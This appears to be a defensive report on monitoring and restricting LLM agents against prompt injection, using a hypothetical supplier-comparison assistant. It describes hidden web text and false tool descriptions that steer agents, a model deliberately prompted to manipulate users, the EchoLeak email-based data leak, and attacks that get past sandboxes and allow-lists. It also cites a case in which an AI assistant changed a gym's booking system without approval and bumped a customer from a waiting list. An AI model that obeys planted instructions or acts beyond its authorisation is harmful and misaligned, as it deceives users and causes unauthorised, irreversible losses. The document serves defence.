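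In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested marks that identify manipulation instead of sources. They instructed an LLM to give advice while secretly steering people towards a harmful goal, such as taking high financial risks. After the third reply, their DISARM interface interrupted once to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply, and people could open it to see the relevant phrase highlighted and explained.

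Of the 488 participants, 238 had DISARM and 250 talked to the same model without it. Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief in the statement the model was promoting from 0 to 100. Belief rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the interruption from that of the tags.

This is good evidence that accurate marks can protect people, but accurate marks are hard to produce. DISARM took its tags from the tactic the model chose before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues had an LLM classify replies from the text alone, its labels showed little agreement with those of human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Every participant also faced a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM would make people reject good advice after a false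 alarm.

### Proposed actions

Marks on actions appear when the agent is about to do something. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a plan preview, which shows the intended steps before the agent starts, and a confirmation step, which asks for approval when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. It also recommends letting users pause the agent or take over.

For an order from Birch, the dialog could show the supplier, quantity and total price. If the application keeps a separate taint label for each argument, as FIDES does, the dialog could also show that the quantity came from the employee and the supplier's name came from the comparison. The application should copy these values from the tool call it is about to run, not from the model's description of the order.

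### Drawing the mark where the model can't write

If the model writes the warnings itself, the white paragraph can instruct it to leave them out, or to write "All sources checked, no problems found" above the comparison. If the application displays whatever formatting the model produces, the model could also add a green tick or a copy of the application's shield icon.

Ordinary code should draw the mark in a part of the screen that the model's text can't reach, such as a bar above the answer. It should also stop the model's text from covering the bar or imitating its design, for example by blocking images and custom styles in the answer. The code should create a citation link only if the log shows that the application fetched the linked page, since a model can invent a convincing reference.

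*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether a fake notice on a bank's website could get customers to log in without the usual sign that the site was genuine. That sign was a picture each customer had chosen, shown beside the password box. The researchers replaced it with a notice that the bank was upgrading this feature. Of 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

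A mark outside the text isn't copied with it, so if the employee pastes the comparison into an email to the manager, the manager won't see the bar. The application could add a line about the warning whenever someone copies or exports the answer, as long as ordinary code also adds that line.

### What 303 people noticed

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent is deceiving them. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each person three realistic tasks from a set of nine. They had compromised the agent in every task. The instructions focused on getting the work done and didn't present the study as a security test.

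In one task, much like the purchasing comparison, participants asked an agent to find the best transport option, and a false tool description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's price. In another, hidden text in a résumé made the agent overstate a job candidate's qualifications. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and the attacks had worked in 98.9% of trial runs, so almost every participant received a manipulated result.

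Each participant had one of three warnings:

- a static notice, shown once at the start
- a persistent reminder, with an icon and a short warning beside every reply
- an interrupting alert, a dialog that appeared when the output was suspicious and that people had to acknowledge before continuing

The researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted "Yes" and "Unsure" answers as sensing a problem. To count as identifying the attack, a participant also had to describe it correctly.

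| Warning | All participants | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Even with the interrupting alert, people sensed something wrong only one time in four. Only 2.7% identified the attack with the static notice, and apparently 17.2% did with the alert. Only 24% of people given the static notice confirmed seeing it. Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants felt sure that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest.

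The alert's effect varied greatly by task:

| Task | Sensed a problem with static notice | Sensed a problem with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. In the cover letter task, the attack made the agent spell "University" as "Universität", which a reader can see at once. In the transport task, a participant would have had to look up the competitor's real price. The odd spelling may also just have been easier to notice. Under either explanation, the purchasing employee would have trouble noticing a problem, because the comparison looks normal and finding the missing complaints means searching the inbox.

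Some warnings also made people more comfortable with an agent that was deceiving them. Participants who missed the attacks despite the reminder or alert often reported trusting AI more afterwards. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Ratings of the experience fit this pattern. Among people who missed the attacks, the average rating out of 5 was 4.12 with the static notice, 4.30 with the reminder and 4.59 with the alert. People who saw the alert and sensed a problem gave 3.96. Li and colleagues conclude that users value being interrupted, but the highest ratings came from people who saw the alert and still missed the attacks. An operator who judged an alert by user satisfaction could easily keep one that doesn't work.

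### Checking the study's figures

The study describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The reported percentages match the tables if each person's three tasks count separately. The number of attempts in which people sensed a problem then follows from the percentages:

| Warning | People | Task attempts | Sensed a problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
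| Static notice | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |
| All | 303 | 909 | 128 | 14.1% |

The study also reports the overall rate of 14.1%, which supports this reading. The 8.6% is therefore a share of task attempts, although the study's summary presents it as a share of participants. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their tasks.

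The gap between the static notice and the two stronger warnings is too large to be due to chance. But the reminder and the alert differ by only nine attempts out of 180, which could easily be chance. The unequal groups also make it unclear how Li and colleagues assigned people to them. If they recruited many of the static-notice group separately, differences between the people in each group could explain part of the result.

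The study also uses 2.7% for two different measures. It is usually the share of correct identifications with the static notice, but in one passage the study calls it a "perception rate" and compares it with 17.2% for the alert. Both figures are probably identification rates, since the perception rates are 8.6% and 25.0%. The 2.7% matches 15 of 549 attempts, and the 17.2% matches 31 of 180.

The study had no group without a warning, but this is a minor weakness because most people didn't notice the static notice. A more serious weakness is that every task contained an attack. A dialog about suspicious output gives people a reason to answer "Unsure" even if they've found nothing wrong, and they might answer the same way about a comparison that contained no attack. The rise in correct identifications is better evidence that the alert helped. But the study can't show how many good answers people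 would reject because of false alarms, or how quickly they would learn to ignore the dialog.

Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% in the transport task means roughly three people. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

Li and colleagues attribute the experts' lower rates to a kind of tunnel vision, in which specialists judge the quality of the work and don't question how the agent produced it. The evidence for this is weak. Across all three warnings, experts sensed a problem in 44 of 357 attempts (12.3%) and other participants in 84 of 552 (15.2%), a gap that chance could explain. The two groups also did different mixes of tasks, because people with relevant backgrounds were given the coding and medical ones. The results do suggest that technical expertise gives little protection, which is enough reason to show warnings to IT staff too.

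### Warnings in web browsers

Older research on browser warnings shows that some work much better than others. Schechter and colleagues gave 67 bank customers a series of tasks that required logging in, and made the signs of an attack more obvious each time. The number of usable results fell slightly from one step to the next.

| Change to the login page | People who still entered their password |
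|---|---|
| The padlock icon and "https" disappeared | 63 of 63 |
| The customer's chosen picture disappeared | 58 of 60 |
| A full-page security warning appeared | 30 of 57 |

All participants saw the changes in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people more suspicious by the time the warning appeared. Still, the first two changes required people to notice that something was missing, and almost nobody did. A purchasing assistant that put a green tick on safe comparisons would have the same weakness, because the employee would have to notice a missing tick. Reassuring marks can also lead people to ignore real warnings, as one participant did with the full-page warning after seeing the correct picture.

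People were more careful when the risk to them was real. Despite the full-page warning, 36% of those using their own accounts entered their password, compared with 63% of those playing a role with a test account. Li and colleagues' participants also played roles, such as a manager choosing a job candidate, so people may be somewhat more alert in their real work.

Data from real use is more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed records of more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings about a site's encrypted connection and 70% of Chrome's, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. The two browsers had different users as well as different designs, so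 design may not explain the whole gap.

These warnings fill the window and stop the page from loading until the user makes a choice. Users also lose little by leaving a strange website. The purchasing employee has more to lose by rejecting the comparison, because they need a supplier by the end of the day. A warning is easier to ignore when it offers no other way to finish the job. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt also advised designers to limit how many warnings people see.

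### Approving requests out of habit

Warning fatigue means paying less attention to warnings after seeing too many. Coding agents produce a lot of warnings because many ask permission before each command or file change. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

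In a controlled test, an outside company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code, and at one point it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for that drop, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than they would with their own code. Anthropic published the results to support making its automated judge the default, and the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low, and these approvals would be a reliable defence only if the rate were much higher under more realistic conditions.

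Users also avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users react differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. They may reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the figure shows that people read and judge a proposal when it comes once, at a natural pause, and concerns something they understand.

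Showing people more of the agent's work is no substitute for this. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on the reasoning an agent displays because it takes too long to read or contains too much information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users often don't realise at the time that they have stopped checking an agent's work properly. Operators therefore can't count on employees to report when they start ignoring the warnings.

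### A poor mark and a better one

A poor mark for the purchasing assistant might look like this:

```
! AI can make mistakes. This answer may contain content
  from untrusted sources. Please review it carefully.
```

The statement is true of every comparison, so it can't help anyone find the few that hidden text has distorted. It also doesn't identify a source, so "review it carefully" could mean rereading three websites and an inbox, and most people will reasonably stop reading the statement.

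A better mark appears only when the software has found something specific:

```
! Check before ordering from Birch
  Birch's web page contains text hidden from visitors.
  The assistant read it before writing this comparison.

  [View the hidden text]
  [Open the 2 emails the assistant read]
  [Compare again without the hidden text]
```

Ordinary code can produce all of this from the log. The wording comes from a fixed template, so Birch can't write reassurance into the warning. The hidden text appears only if the employee asks for it, in a box clearly labeled as written by Birch.

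The employee can check the warning in about a minute. The two emails show the late deliveries, and a new comparison without the hidden text may produce a different recommendation. One new comparison isn't proof, but it gives the employee a usable alternative as well as a warning.

Quick checking also makes false alarms less disruptive. Suppose the hidden text is a harmless menu for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind visitors. The employee can open it, see what it is and carry on. With the poor mark, the employee couldn't tell a false alarm from a real one.

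The assistant should interrupt only when an action depends on the suspicious source. While the employee is reading, a warning bar above the supplier comparison is enough. If the employee tries to order from Birch, a dialog can repeat the warning and require a decision, but an order from Alder can go through without a dialog. Plain source links can stay beside the suppliers' claims because they don't interrupt the employee.

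Even if the mark is well designed, the detector will miss some attacks and some readers will overlook problems it flags. If a detector caught 90% of the distorted comparisons and employees sensed a problem in 25% of those it flagged, they would sense a problem in only about 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of all distorted comparisons. The specific wording and direct links should raise that 25%, but no experiment has tested this design.

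An operator can test the mark in a small trial with two conditions missing from Li and colleagues' study. Some employees would see no mark, and some comparisons would contain no attack. Some of the attack-free comparisons should also be marked, as false alarms. The trial would measure how many distorted comparisons the mark helps people catch and how many good ones they reject.

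## What does monitoring miss, and when is restricting the system better?

Monitoring will not prevent all harm from untrusted content, even with complete logs, a good detector and a clear on-screen warning. The content may contain no instruction to detect, the model's answer may leave something out, or the alarm may come after the damage is done.

### False content without instructions

An injection detector won't flag Birch's claim that 98% of its deliveries arrive on time, because the claim contains no injected instructions. The log records the claim accurately and a source link correctly shows the employee that it came from Birch, but the comparison is still wrong. Zhang and colleagues identify retrieval from untrusted sources as one way such misinformation arises.

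ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with five partner agencies, recommends checking the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. The purchasing firm's best source is its own delivery records. Suppose they show 40 deliveries from Birch, six of them late. If each delivery independently had a 2% chance of being late, the probability of six or more late ones would be

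$P(X \geq 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{40}{k} \, 0.02^k \, 0.98^{40-k} \approx 0.00014$

or about 1 in 7,000, so ordinary code could flag the claim. Birch may still be telling the truth about its customers as a whole, but the figure is a poor guide for this firm.

The firm has no such records for a supplier it has never used, so the employee would need outside evidence. A directory and two review sites that all reprint Birch's own figure provide no further evidence for it.

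### Omissions

The missing warehouse complaints are harder to catch than a false figure, because the employee has no claim on screen to question.

An operator can make some omissions visible by requiring a set format for the answer. If every comparison must have a "complaints" entry for each supplier, the model has to report the complaints, leave the entry blank or write "none". Someone can then check whether "none" is true. To help with that, ordinary code could add a note beside the entry that the assistant read two emails about Birch's deliveries, with links to both.

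This only helps with omissions the operator anticipated. A complaints entry wouldn't reveal that the model had left out Birch's minimum order. It also fails if the inbox search missed the emails, perhaps because the warehouse staff call Birch "the box people".

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm can prevent harm only if someone can act on it in time:

$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{final}}$

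Here $t_{\text{final}}$ is the time until nobody can undo the action. Suppose Birch starts printing custom boxes 30 minutes after an order and then refuses cancellations. If the detector flags the order within a second but a reviewer opens the alert two hours later, the alert is correct but too late to cancel the order. An email with confidential prices can't be undone once sent, so a monitor must check it before it goes out and be able to stop it. The operator can sometimes allow more time for review, for example by holding every order for four hours before sending it.

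Problems can also be discovered too late when no injection is involved. ASD (2026) describes an August case in which an AI assistant, without approval, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. A log could have helped the gym's staff find out what had happened, but only after the customer had lost their place.

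Logs can even contribute to the delay. ASD gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. No alert goes off, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

### EchoLeak: what monitoring could have shown

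In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click anything. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the flaw, called EchoLeak, put at risk whatever Copilot could access, including chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations.

Aim Security said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, and the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none". Although there is no known attack to investigate, the demonstration was detailed enough to work out what each kind of monitoring could have contributed.

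| | Before Copilot answered | As the answer appeared | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Could have flagged the email, but missed it | Could have stopped the answer, but the output filter also failed | With an update, could search for similar emails |
| Log | That the email had arrived | That Copilot had used an outside email and internal files together | Which sessions and files to investigate |
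| Visual mark | Nothing | That the answer drew on an outside email | Nothing more, unless the user reported it |

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Microsoft's detector for such emails missed this one, and that Copilot's answer gave no sign that the email had played a part, an omission like that of the missing complaints. At most, the user would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

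The log would have been most useful to someone who already knew about the attack. Copilot's audit record has a field for flagging injections, but that field depends on the detector that failed. Office assistants routinely use an outside email and an internal file in the same session, so the combination would hardly have stood out. Some records from that period also lacked file names.

A mark added by ordinary code could have shown the user that the answer drew on an outside email. But the data leaked as soon as the answer appeared on screen, so even a perfect mark would not have prevented the leak. It might have led the user to report the problem, which would have protected other people.

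Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports a first fix in April 2025 and new problems in May, with the whole process taking about five months. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* instead describes the April fix as ready but delayed. It also reports that Microsoft first tried to block each route the attack could take, but this failed because there were too many routes and the AI behaved unpredictably.

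According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. They note that this makes Copilot less useful because it may ignore relevant information. If the purchasing assistant had the same restriction, a malicious email couldn't influence it, but it also couldn't read a quote from Cedar.

### The case for monitoring first

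Zhang and colleagues start from the principle that all complex software has defects. They argue that the problem is worse in LLM applications than in most software, because the model's behaviour varies and nobody can prove it will stay within limits. Failures can also start at many points, including retrieved documents, tools and the user's messages. Operators should therefore treat failures as a normal part of running the system.

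They also argue that these failures are hard to notice. Ordinary software often fails visibly, for example with a crash or an error message. A manipulated LLM may produce a fluent answer, such as the purchasing comparison, that looks wrong only to someone who knows the context. An operator who isn't collecting evidence may never learn that anything happened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to trustworthy use is the lack of system-wide monitoring, not the limits of current models.

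This is a strong argument for having monitoring, but a weaker one for putting it first, because if failures are certain, there is equally good reason to limit the damage they can do. The lack of guarantees also applies only to the model, not to the code around it. An operator can't prove that the assistant will ignore the white paragraph, but can make sure it has no tool for sending email.

Restrictions can fail too, which is the best additional argument for monitoring. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands made the attack easier, because the operator had already approved the commands it needed. In other cases, an agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the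 agent. An operator who relied on the list or the sandbox alone would have had no warning.

Fogel also wants monitoring that runs as fast as the agents do, with automatic ways to stop them, because an attack can unfold in minutes or hours.

### The case for restriction first

Willison advises against ever combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find confidential data and send it out. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as another example of this combination and a variant of attacks already found in a dozen other products.

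The purchasing assistant has all three, since it reads a private inbox and untrusted supplier pages and can send orders. Removing its email and ordering tools wouldn't be enough, because any tool that can request a web page can also send information out, as Willison points out.

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If a detector misses 5% of attempts and its misses are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

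$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$

The same 20 attempts would also set off about 19 alarms, so the operator could block the sender after the first few. But this works only if someone responds quickly, and attackers who adapt can reduce the number of alarms. Removing a capability from the system protects the firm regardless of how the attacker words the email.

Meta's "rule of two", which Poireault describes, is a milder version of Willison's advice. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session unless a human approves what it does. The purchasing assistant could come close to following this rule if it fetched all the suppliers' pages first, then lost its network access, and only then opened the inbox. The model would still read the white paragraph but would have no direct way to send the emails to Birch. However, it couldn't open another page, such as Cedar's order form, after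 reading the inbox.

Fogel calls both ideas helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. For example, Birch's attack on the comparison needs the model to read the page and leave out the private emails, but it doesn't need the model to send anything.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, applies this approach to ChatGPT. It uses program code to disable or limit certain features, whether or not a detector has found anything suspicious. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June 2026.

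It limits or turns off features including live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only copies that OpenAI has already saved, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An organisation's administrators can choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

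A purchasing employee would notice the difference. Deep Research includes shopping research, which is similar to comparing suppliers. A saved copy of Alder's page might show last month's prices. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which it designed for people at higher risk, such as executives and security staff.

Lockdown Mode is designed to keep data from leaving, so it doesn't prevent a misleading answer. A saved copy of Birch's page can contain the same white paragraph and false delivery figure as the live page. No restriction on the assistant's tools would stop the employee from reading the resulting comparison and ordering from Birch by phone. If an administrator allows an app to send messages, data could also leave that way.

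### What governments advise

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's main guidance on prompt injection, published in December 2025, technical director David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection gives developers false hope because prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

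David C advises developers to focus more on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. One simple rule is that when an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Birch can't read the firm's inbox or place its orders, so an assistant that has just read Birch's page shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from checking the inbox for complaints about Birch. The operator could avoid that by having a separate agent search the inbox.

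Monitoring comes last in David C's list of measures. Operators should log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early.

In May 2026, ASD and its partners, including the NCSC, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The agencies also want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, though they admit the resulting logs can be huge and repetitive.

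The NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency recommends sandboxes for higher-risk agents and networks that block connections by default where possible. The NCSC also says operators should monitor these agents in real time and be able to halt them immediately. It warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model, and says formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

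### Combining the two

These positions differ mostly on where to start. Zhang and colleagues, Willison and the government agencies all expect some attacks to get past the model's own defences. David C, Fogel and the agencies all want limits and monitoring together. Greenberg reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for use if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

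For some harms, a simple calculation shows how the two work together. If program code lets the assistant spend at most $r$ pounds a day, and the firm takes $T$ days to notice and stop a problem, the loss $L$ can't exceed

$L \leq r \, T$

With a limit of £600 a day and a thorough review every three days, the firm can lose at most £1,800. Restriction lowers the daily limit, $r$, and monitoring shortens the time between reviews, $T$, so halving either one halves the maximum loss. This calculation doesn't cover harm that happens all at once. For example, one email could reveal every price in the inbox, and only a restriction or a check before sending can prevent that.

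Operators should therefore put restriction first where harm can't be undone, and can rely more on monitoring elsewhere. Advice is reversible only until someone acts on it. The table adopts the agencies' idea of classifying actions, but classifies them only by reversibility. Operators should also consider impact, because asking people to approve every trivial email would teach them to approve without reading.

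| | Logging | Marking | Approval | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversible advice**, such as a supplier comparison | Always, including the sources | Source links always; a warning when software finds a specific problem | Not for reading it, only for actions based on it | Rarely; remove sources the firm can't use safely |
| **Reversible actions**, such as saving a note or placing an order that the firm can cancel | Always, with what staff need to undo the action | Show what changed and how to undo it | Above a spending limit, or when untrusted content chose the supplier | If nobody has tested that undoing it works |
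| **Irreversible actions**, such as paying a new account or sending confidential files outside | Before and after the action, though a log can't prevent the harm | In the approval dialog, with the origin of each detail | Before every high-impact action, after checking the details against independent records | If the firm couldn't tolerate a mistake, or the approver can't check the details |
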